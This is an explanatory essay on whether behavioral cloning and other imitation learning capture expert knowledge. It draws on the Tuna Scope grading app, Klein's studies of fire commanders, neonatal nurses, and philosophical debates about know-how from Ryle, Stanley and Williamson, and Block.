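# Does Imitating Expert Behavior Preserve the Knowledge Behind It?

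## What is being copied, and what might be lost?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act like an expert from recorded examples of the expert's work. It suits tasks that people do well but struggle to specify, like driving or picking up an awkwardly shaped object, because the developer needs someone who already performs well rather than a formula for good performance. In the simplest form, behavioral cloning, the model learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. The result is a copy, meaning a model built to reproduce someone's decisions, and it can be anything from a linear equation to a large language model. The copy may or may not also contain the knowledge behind those decisions.

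Japanese wholesalers grade a frozen tuna by looking at the cut surface of its tail, a skill that takes about ten years to learn and that too few people are learning. An advertising company, Dentsu (2019), announced an app, Tuna Scope, meant to preserve this skill. The developers photographed tail sections, paired each photograph with the grade a craftsman had given the fish on a scale of four or five steps, and trained an image-recognition model on the pairs. In a trial at a processing plant in the port of Yaizu, the app agreed with human inspection 85 percent of the time. The project's leader, Kazuhiro Shimura, said in an interview on Dentsu's website that the model was trained for a month on data from more than 4,000 yellowfin tuna and that the human inspector in the comparison had 35 years of experience.

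Suppose the app improves until it matches the veteran on 98 of every 100 ordinary yellowfin, and the veteran then retires. The plant now knows that a photograph of the tail contains enough information to predict the veteran's grade on ordinary fish, and that the model can extract it. This is valuable because graders struggle to put the skill into words. But the plant doesn't know which features of the photograph the model relies on, which grade was right when the app and the veteran disagreed, or how the app would grade a fish unlike any of the 4,000. The 98 percent also needs careful interpretation, because if seven fish in ten earn the same grade, an app that gives every fish that grade will agree with the veteran 70 percent of the time.

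The app's promoters drew a larger conclusion in an award entry on the website of Spikes Asia, an advertising festival. They described Tuna Scope as the first AI to acquire a professional skill and said it agreed with artisans more than 90 percent of the time. In the interview, Shimura used a similar figure for a narrower measure, how often the app recognized tuna that artisans had rated highly. Shingo Ishii, a tuna buyer who was using the app at work, told Kelly (2020), a Reuters reporter, that he thought he could still beat it. We can't tell from an agreement rate on routine fish whether he or the promoters were right.

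### How behavioral cloning works

Developers first record demonstrations, which are sequences of situations and the expert's actions in them. For example, a person might steer a robot with a joystick while a computer stores the robot's sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. Office work now supplies demonstrations too. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the plan, the company let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Such a log records what an employee typed and clicked, but not the options the employee considered and dropped.

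The developers then cut the demonstrations into separate pairs, each with one situation and one action, and fit a predictor to them. For a choice from a fixed menu, such as a grade, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the standard measure of error, which averages to:

error = −(1/M) × Σ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

M is the number of pairs, sⱼ is a situation, aⱼ is what the expert did in it, and π(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the probability the model assigns to that action. A fish adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model assigns the veteran's grade a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Training makes small, repeated changes to the model's internal numbers to lower the average.

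This formula includes neither the expert's reasons nor the outcome, such as whether the tuna tasted good. The method instead assumes, as Santana notes, that the expert acted optimally. Two models that assign the same probabilities get the same score, even if they rely on quite different features of a photograph.

Once the error is low enough, the developers let the model act without the expert. In a task with many steps, each action affects what the model faces next. IEEE's overview *Imitation learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that drifts slightly toward the edge of its lane. The human driver rarely went there, so the training data contain few examples of what to do. The car is now off-distribution, meaning in a situation unlike those in its training data, and small errors can lead to more errors. A model can also go off-distribution without making a mistake, because the world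 has changed or someone has given it a new kind of case. For example, a model trained to grade yellowfin tuna is off-distribution as soon as it receives a photograph of a bluefin.

Tuna Scope grades each fish in a single step, and that grade has no effect on the next fish, so it can't drift as the car does. Most engineers would call it an image classifier trained by ordinary supervised learning. But the logic is the same, with the picture as the situation and the specialist's label as the action, whether the specialist is a fish wholesaler or a radiologist reading scans.

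Language models also learn by imitation. In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. The text so far is the situation, and the writer's next word is the action. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote that text, including both experts and cranks.

Developers can then narrow the imitation to a particular profession. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on 4,479 short research pitches in management, each drawn from a published article, to predict which of four tiers of journal had published the article. On 120 new pitches, where guessing would score 25 percent, the best model scored 59.2 percent. The majority vote of a panel drawn from 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 percent.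 The comparison puts the editors at a slight disadvantage, since the pitches left out the methods and results that editors normally read. The "expert" here is a whole field, whose accumulated decisions the model copied. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a proxy for quality, but the field may not have chosen well.

### Imitation and reward

Current language models learn from more than imitation. After training a model to predict human text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward based on how well it did, and becomes more likely to do what earned higher rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the attempts by checking a proof or running the code against tests. Gong and colleagues credit this kind of training with the large recent advances in such fields.

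Imitation training rewards a model for doing what the expert did, including the expert's mistakes, while training on results rewards whatever works. A model trained on results can therefore arrive at methods that no demonstrator used, but someone has to be able to score the results. A reward-based tuna grader would have to learn from how the fish tasted, which is slow and expensive to find out. Dentsu did gather a little of this information by selling about 1,000 plates of the app's top-rated tuna at a sushi restaurant in Tokyo Station, where about 89 percent of the customers who ordered it were highly satisfied. However, the labels in the app's training set were graders' verdicts.

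In practice, the line between imitation and reinforcement learning can blur. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a June 2026 account from the investment firm, describes a language model that learned to sort financial documents as the firm's investors would. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, but success meant matching a set of labels. Outside workers supplied the first version of these labels, and the firm's experts then re-examined every case where a trained model disagreed with them. A model rewarded for agreeing with an expert is still a copy, whatever algorithm produced it. So it helps to ask where a system's training signal came from. A proof checker can reward a correct proof that no mathematician would have thought of, while an investor's label can only reward agreement with the investor.

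### Why copy experts instead of asking them?

Asking experts what they know would be easier than copying what they do, but they often can't explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of why. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't explain how they do it.

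Employers wanted this kind of knowledge long before they had computers. Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), cites Frederick Winslow Taylor, the early-twentieth-century engineer who sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to write down what workers knew from habit and word of mouth. Observation can catch things that an interview would miss. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, were developing a home bread machine but could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him and practicing for a time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then needed another year to build a machine that did the same.

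Behavioral cloning could do Tanaka's job at scale, and some evidence suggests it can capture knowledge that experts have trouble putting into words. Bridgewater found that leading language models averaged about 50 percent accuracy on six sorting tasks when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions from the firm's own experts raised that to the mid-70s, and the best prompted model reached 78.2 percent. A model trained on expert-checked labels reached 84.7 percent. The labels seem to have conveyed something that the instructions did not, but the 6.5-point gap doesn't measure the investors' tacit knowledge, because the trained and prompted models also differed in other ways.

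A model that imitates experts can learn some of what they know but can't put into words, because some of that knowledge shows in what they do. It is less clear whether the model can learn the knowledge that seldom shows in their recorded behavior.

### Three abilities

A copy of an expert's behavior can be tested on whether it adapts to new conditions, notices anomalies and revises practice, as a competent practitioner does. These abilities are a better standard than "knowledge", which is too loose a term to test against. A copy that has them along with the routine skill has captured the expert's competence, while a surface imitation agrees with the expert on familiar cases but lacks them.

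Adapting means continuing to do the job well when conditions change. According to SeafoodSource's *Dentsu continues to advance smartphone grading app TUNA SCOPE*, graders of bluefin and bigeye tuna check the color at the collar, the fat in the belly wall and a core sample, and may touch the flesh to judge its texture. A yellowfin specialist who switched species would have to learn all this, but could start by cutting fish open and tasting them. Tuna Scope worked only on yellowfin at the time, though Shimura told SeafoodSource that it could handle other species once somebody fed in the data. That is probably true, but the data would have to include grades from people who already know how to judge a bluefin, so those people would be doing the adapting.

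Noticing anomalies means recognizing that a case doesn't fit, or that the usual evidence is no longer trustworthy. The anthropologist Julian Orr recorded an example among Xerox repair technicians in the 1980s, which SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) retells. A photocopier produced plenty of error codes and crashed whenever anyone tested it, but the codes didn't match the crashes. Company documentation matched each error to a code and each code to a fix, so the only official option left was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled too. They spent five hours telling each other about a dozen stories of other copiers with similar symptoms, and checking them against the machine, until they found the fault. A copy trained on error codes and the repairs that followed would have produced a repair for every code that came up, and would have needed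 some reason to doubt the codes to do better.

Revising a practice means changing the standard itself, for ordinary cases as well as strange ones. The investors at Bridgewater did this in a small way when they revised the task of sorting news articles by relevance. They pointed out that a story about a small company's stock market debut is relevant to finance but doesn't interest someone who invests based on the state of whole economies. They therefore proposed three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A classifier trained only on past decisions with two labels could match those decisions perfectly, but it couldn't produce a third label or show that the categories were wrong.

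The definition of a copy doesn't rule out these abilities. A language model trained on text that included thousands of repair reports, some of them misdiagnoses, might well flag an error code that made no sense. But a copy's agreement with the expert on routine cases is poor evidence of whether it has these abilities. If one fish in a thousand is anomalous, a copy that gets every anomaly wrong and everything else right will agree with the veteran 99.9 percent of the time.

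### When the skill lapses

The answer matters most to organizations that are about to lose their experts. A company that believes it has safely stored their knowledge has little reason to keep paying for apprentices, and it may not discover its mistake until conditions change. Ford recently ran into a version of this problem. Over three years, it hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well, as Rogelberg reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026). Charles Poon, who runs Ford's vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that AI plus its written design requirements would yield a high-quality product. Many of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone could draw on what they knew, according to Quartz (2026).

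The tools that Poon described at Ford had taken in design requirements, not a record of engineers' decisions, so Ford's story is not one of a failed copy. The company kept using AI and credits it, along with the veterans, for better quality. In 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth for quality a year earlier. But the fix depended on having veterans to hire. A fish plant that stopped training graders would need about ten years to produce another one, and without one it would have nobody to label the bluefin.

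## What do experts know that routine decisions do not show?

Experts adapt to new conditions, notice anomalies and revise a practice using knowledge that can go years without affecting what they do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from firefighting. In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began interviewing fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, for a US Army-funded study of how skilled people make decisions with almost no time.

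### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, to describe difficult incidents. From these accounts they identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers compared options at fewer than 12 percent of these points, although the researchers had guessed that commanders in a hurry would still compare two options, if only two. At more than 80 percent, the officers recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for. They rarely felt that they had decided anything. To identify alternatives, the interviewers often had to ask what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves.

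Klein's team called this recognition-primed decision making. According to *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997), an expert who recognizes a situation knows what is likely to happen next, which cues matter, which goals are realistic and what people typically do. For example, one commander found flames climbing a laundry chute from the basement of an apartment building. He knew that a fire moving up a shaft is best hit from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor and expected to contain it. Then he saw smoke from the eaves at the front. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth-floor ceiling and spreading along the hall. His understanding of the situation changed, and his goal was now to get people out. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, had to stay clear, and he called a second alarm to bring more firefighters.

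If there is time, or if something seems wrong, the commander imagines how the action would play out before ordering it. If it seems likely to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that fails, moves on to the next most typical action. The commander is looking for the first option that works, which may not be the best one.

The commander of a rescue on a highway overpass went through all these steps. A semiconscious woman who had jumped was dangling face down from the supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front, and turning her over would have endangered both her and his crew. Attaching it from behind would have strained her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a way to adapt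 it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind. He considered these four options one at a time, in less than a minute.

A log of the rescue might show only that the commander ordered a ladder belt, not the harness he rejected or his reason for rejecting it. That reason was the only thing that made a ladder belt a good idea. A copy trained on such logs might learn to order ladder belts for people hanging from overpasses, including people hanging face up, for whom the harness would be better. The copy would also preserve his mistake of using a belt made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The slender woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

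In an experiment Klein describes, most of the first moves that skilled chess players mentioned were good ones. He and his colleagues showed 16 players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas were among those 20. Klein also reports that experienced people made between 50 and 95 percent of their decisions by recognition in studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others.

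The fireground percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on commanders' memories of how they were thinking, which may be wrong, and on how the researchers sorted those memories. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would sort them the same way. Klein and colleagues presented the model as a hypothesis. They studied how the commanders made decisions but did not try to establish whether those decisions were good.

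### Expectations that leave no trace

An expert who has recognized a situation knows what should happen next, so they can notice when it doesn't. One officer in the study led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and sprayed it. The water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The real fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

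The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues' plainer explanation is that the heat, noise and effect of water did not go together as they normally do.

At the other house fires this officer had fought, the water had the effect he expected each time, so he carried on. If it hadn't, he might have retreated. An officer with no such expectation would have carried on too, so their records would be identical until the fire where the floor was about to give way.

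Some of these expectations are precise. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the apparent source and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is hitting the right place. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. If the smoke had turned whitish, he would have kept spraying, and a log of his actions would have looked the same as if he had never checked the smoke.

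A model trained by behavioral cloning can learn to check the smoke only from cases where the smoke changed what the commander did. It might succeed with enough of these cases and a camera to record the smoke. But a mismatch of this kind prompted a new assessment at only three of the 156 decision points, even though the researchers had asked for difficult incidents. Such moments would presumably be even rarer in a routine log. A model trained to predict both the smoke and the commander's orders would have much more to learn from, because every ordinary fire would be an example of what normally happens next.

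Routine decisions also don't show when an expert would choose differently. At a simple house fire, a commander sent a crew inside with a hose. Interviewers asked him about breaking some windows and spraying from the back, which might have been faster. He explained that this would drive the fire further into the house, but could be the right choice if nobody was inside, the house wasn't worth saving or the fire threatened the neighbors. Even a thousand records of crews going into occupied houses worth saving would not show when to spray from outside.

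Sometimes an expert has to recognize that a situation matches nothing they have seen before. When an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, the fire chiefs of the surrounding small towns had no experience with anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The chiefs compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in this fire, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. They knew that most of their skill did not apply, so they took a day off from fighting the fire to plan, and eventually called in consultants who had handled such fires before and saw immediately what to do. An imitator that has to choose from a fixed list of firefighting actions can't respond this way unless the list includes asking for help.

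### Asking about the hard cases

Klein's team developed its interviews into a technique called the critical decision method. The interviewer chooses one incident, usually recent, in which a less experienced person might have failed. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions. The two build a timeline together, and the interviewer goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what they expected, what they were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. The fireground interviews generally took two hours each, and each incident took another three to seven hours to analyze.

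An interviewer trying to learn what an expert knows should ask about an incident that was hard but not completely new. Klein and MacGregor (1988) point out in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* that routine work has become so automatic that experts have little to say about it. In a completely new situation, the expert is a novice, and an interviewer will learn how they reason but not much about what they know of their field. If that's right, logs of routine decisions are a poor place to look for expertise, even though most organizations have plenty of them.

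The method worked well with nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), two researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, asked the nurses about specific babies and drew out a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training program. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews that used the same method to ask about recognizing sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. The interviews supplied realistic scenarios for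 training nursing students.

A related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), shows such knowledge more clearly. Militello interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20 to 40 percent of the newborns who developed it, and asked about cases they had caught, cases they had missed and false alarms. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs, such as a growing belly, are ambiguous because most babies in intensive care show them at some point, so the nurses relied on knowing what should come next if the disease was developing. One or two early bowel signs made them watch for more, and for signs of infection such as a change in color or activity. If two or more bowel signs appeared together with signs of infection, they usually called a doctor or the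 nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a discolored abdomen, was an emergency.

Much of this skill is deciding not to act yet. A nurse who notices that a baby's belly has grown, finds a harmless explanation in the chart and keeps watching may leave no record of having done anything. But Militello didn't measure how often the nurses' judgments were correct, and she found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with less experience. She suspected that the less experienced nurses, who all had at least two years in nursing, already knew too much to serve as novices.

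A model trained on video of the babies, paired with records of when the nurses raised an alarm, could pick up cues that nobody has named. It couldn't learn a cue from charts that leave it out. So one good use of these interviews is to find out what to record before training a model to imitate the nurses.

### Why watching is not enough

People, like machines, struggle to pick up tacit knowledge by watching experts. *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) gives two reasons. First, some parts of a skill matter only under pressure or in exceptional circumstances, so even a diligent student may never see them. Second, the student has to know which parts of an expert's performance are essential and which are incidental, and that knowledge is itself tacit.

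A model can train on far more fires than an apprentice could attend, so its training will include more rare events, as long as somebody recorded them. Training on many experts can also average out incidental habits that differ between them, but a habit they all share looks the same in the data as part of the skill.

Miton and DeDeo also propose an explanation for how people pass on these skills anyway. They treat a skill as a list of choices that have to fit together. A horse rider, for example, can hold her hands high or low and her back straight or relaxed, and some combinations feel better than others. In a simulation with 30 such choices, the teacher corrected only four, and the student adjusted the rest until they fitted. About 70 percent of the simulated students learned exactly the teacher's version of the skill. Among simulated students who only copied, with the same average accuracy,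 about 0.1 percent did. Copying rarely succeeds because the student has to get every choice right. If a student copies each choice correctly 80 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 30 right is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800.

These students are simulated, and the result depends on the assumption that the choices constrain each other strongly enough to guide the learner, so the percentages shouldn't be expected to hold in a real riding school. But the mechanism fits the story of Ikuko Tanaka, who learned to knead bread from a hotel baker. She practiced as well as watched, so she could feel how the dough responded to her own hands. Behavioral cloning removes that feedback, because the model receives only a record of the baker's movements.

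The simulation also implies that a tacit skill is almost impossible to recover once lost. If so, an organization should check whether its copy has the skill while someone there can still teach it.

### When there is little to preserve

Some experts, unlike those discussed so far, lack real knowledge behind their judgments. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, worked with Klein for several years to work out when to trust professional intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

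Firefighting and medicine mostly meet the first condition, because a building that is about to collapse or a baby who is falling ill will probably show early signs. Stock picking does not meet it, because if public information reliably predicted how a share would perform, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting does not meet it either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock, who found after 15 years of research that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. A model could reproduce those experts' forecasts perfectly and still contain almost no knowledge of the future, because the experts had almost none.

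The same person can meet the conditions in one task but not in another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein warn that the analyst's confidence won't show which judgments are skilled. An organization that wants to copy an expert therefore needs to ask, for each kind of decision, how the expert could have learned to make it well. A tuna wholesaler could plausibly have learned to grade fish by cutting up and tasting ones he had just graded.

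Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. If a hospital had trained a model on his hunches, it would have made the same predictions, and the patients' charts would have seemed to confirm them. Those predictions would have stopped being accurate once he retired or started washing his hands.

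## Does reproducing skilled behavior count as knowing how?

Most people would say that a fire commander who can't explain his decisions still knows how to fight fires. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle built a theory on judgments like this one in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He separated knowing how, the ability to do something well, from knowing that, the knowledge of facts, and argued that no amount of factual knowledge adds up to a skill. A well-informed person can still be silly, for example, and a wit who makes good jokes usually can't explain how he makes them.

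If know-how is an ability that people show in what they do, then a model that does what the commander does would seem to have it. But Ryle required more than a good performance, and later philosophers have disputed much of his case.

### The regress argument

Ryle argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that in every intelligent act a person first considers a rule and then carries it out. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly. A man who sees someone drowning could recall thousands of maxims, including recipes, and he needs good sense to pick a relevant one. If good sense always came from considering a rule beforehand, he would need a rule for picking rules, then another for picking that one, and so on without end, so he could never act.

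Someone who finds the right maxim still has to fit it to the case, because maxims are general. A soldier can accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general. Hubert Dreyfus later made a related argument against computer programs built from experts' rules.

Ryle's regress argument proves less than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that a person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but does so automatically, without considering that fact. If people can use facts this way, the regress never starts. Defenders can respond that using a fact always takes some further skill, but then using a skill might also take a further skill, and Ryle would face a regress too.

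The argument shows that intelligent action needn't begin with silently reciting rules, but it leaves open whether skill is some other kind of knowledge of facts. It slightly strengthens the case that systems that copy experts have know-how, since the fact that a tuna-grading app consults no rules between the photograph and the grade doesn't by itself show that the app lacks it.

### Drill and training

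Ryle noted that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly. We save the word for the clockmaker and the trainer. Likewise, two boys may give the same answer to a multiplication problem and look the same doing it, though one works it out and the other answers by rote while thinking about cricket.

Ryle thought the difference lay in what each boy could and would do in other circumstances, not in a hidden mental event. Some such tendencies are simple, like sugar's tendency to dissolve in water, but know-how shows itself in indefinitely many ways. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or by luck, we look at whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether his next shots get closer after a miss, and what advice he gives the soldier beside him. When a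 drunk makes one brilliant chess move, the spectators call it luck because most of his other moves are illegal or pointless and he couldn't say what threat he had escaped.

Ryle also distinguished two ways of teaching, drill and training. Drill repeats a response until the pupil can give it "in his sleep", as when recruits learn to slope arms. Training includes plenty of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment, as in marksmanship or map-reading. Drill produces habits, in which each performance is "a replica of its predecessors", while in an intelligent practice each is "modified by its predecessors". Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind, who teaches himself to walk there as he goes by testing his footing, not repeating mistakes and keeping any new trick that works.

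Behavioral cloning looks a lot like drill. The developers repeat the same pairs of situations and actions until the model gives the expected responses, and then they usually freeze it. A frozen app doesn't learn from the fish it grades. But drill in Ryle's sense aims at one fixed response to each cue, while a trained model can grade photographs it has never received before, which the seal can't do. Some copies can also use correction. When a user corrects a language model mid-conversation, it can often do better on the next case, even though its stored numbers haven't changed.

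Ryle imagined a boy who learns chess without lessons, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they reject. In Ryle's view, the boy knows how to play even if he can't state a single rule. Pure behavioral cloning gives a model examples of others' behavior but no feedback on its own. Ryle also counted the boy's protests at an opponent's illegal moves as part of his know-how. An app that can only output a grade cannot signal that a photograph shows the wrong fish.

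### Knowing that this is a way to do it

For about fifty years most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that after all. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their definition, which uses the example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. It comes to this:

Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some relevant way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she grasps this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

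Stanley and Williamson include the last clause to answer an obvious objection. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone doing the crawl and truly says, "That is a way you could swim." A beginner who believes her now knows that this is a way to swim, but still can't swim. They reply that the beginner knows the right fact but grasps it only as an onlooker.

Critics complain that this "practical" grasp is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it can't solve the problem. Stanley later tried to do without it by saying that the swimmer must know how she could swim in her present physical state, not how she could swim after lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, based on Glick's work, in which a skilled swimmer loses her memory. By watching a recording of herself swimming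 the day before, she learns how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

Carlotta Pavese gives a more definite account, comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program. A program breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to execute, so a system that represents a task this way can do it.

On Pavese's account, a copy meets the part of the definition that the poolside beginner fails, the ability to carry out the steps. Tuna Scope's trained network is a long series of arithmetic steps from photograph to grade, and a computer can carry out every one. But the definition also requires that these steps be a way to grade tuna. If the network had come to rely on the lighting in one plant, they would only be a way to match that plant's graders under that lighting. Pavese also requires knowledge *that* the steps are a way to grade tuna. The beginner has the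 corresponding knowledge, but it is hard to see what in the app would count as having it, since the app was trained only to produce grades.

Many intellectualists would say that the app therefore lacks know-how, because they think people can have a reliable ability without knowing how. In an example from John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright, a novice skater is badly mistaken about how to do a jump called a salchow. But a neurological condition makes her body do something other than what she intends, and by luck she does a perfect salchow every time. She can do the jump, but it sounds wrong to say she knows how. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, describe such cases as a popular way to attack the view that know-how is just ability. Carter has proposed that know-how also requires some intellectual grasp of the method that makes a person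 reliable, though *Skills and savoir-faire* argues against this revision.

This standard may be too strict. In *Dumb like a fox?*, Robertson and Springle (2026) examine three ways intellectualists might explain animals' know-how and find all three inadequate. If the definition excludes a fox's knowledge of how to hunt, an app's failure to meet it is weak evidence that the app lacks anything a grader needs. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also complained that Stanley says surprisingly little in his later book about what a "way" is. This matters a good deal for a copy, because a network that judges fat content from the texture of an image may or may not be grading in the same way as a wholesaler who looks at the tail.

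### A machine that stored every answer

Ryle would judge a copy by what it does and would do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even knowing all of this would not be enough to tell whether something is intelligent. He meant intelligence in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but his argument applies just as well to skill.

Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, and programmers record every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a recorded conversation that starts with that sentence and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that starts with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It will answer sensibly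 whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

The machine would also seem to learn from its mistakes. If the judge corrected it, it would thank her and do better, because the programmers had recorded conversations in which someone responds to correction that way. So the judge couldn't use Ryle's tests to tell it from a person, at least not any that fit into an hour of typing. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

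In his other example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. The moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that Jones can play chess.

Block's argument allows a copy to work differently from the expert. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He also allowed that a machine built with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, however much it owed to its designers. In his view, the conversation machine doesn't qualify because somebody else worked out all its answers in advance.

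The natural reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself puts the number of grammatical 20-word English sentences at about 10³⁰ and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the physical limits in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), accounting for the time signals need to travel through such a large store. He concluded, as he put it in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

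Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. It doesn't help much with real copies, where the question is what probably produces their behavior. Even a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. No tuna grader could have stored them all, so one that does well across a wide variety of new photographs must be doing something besides looking them up.

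A partial table can still handle much routine work. A program that stored 4,000 photographs and gave each new fish the grade of the closest match might do quite well on ordinary yellowfin. Block expected this kind of shortcut too, and suggested combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation of a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was only about 200 lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She wasn't trying to test it, and people who did explore its limits were rarely fooled for long, because they soon typed something its tricks didn't cover.

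### Doing the same thing differently

A tester who varies the conditions also has to know which changes in behavior would be correct. *The Shape of Actions* (1998), by the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of action. In mimeomorphic actions, people try to behave the same way each time, as a golfer does when practicing a swing. Someone who doesn't understand the action can reproduce it by repeating the movements. In polimorphic actions, such as writing a series of love letters, the right behavior varies with the social setting, and only someone who understands the setting can tell what would count as doing the same thing again.

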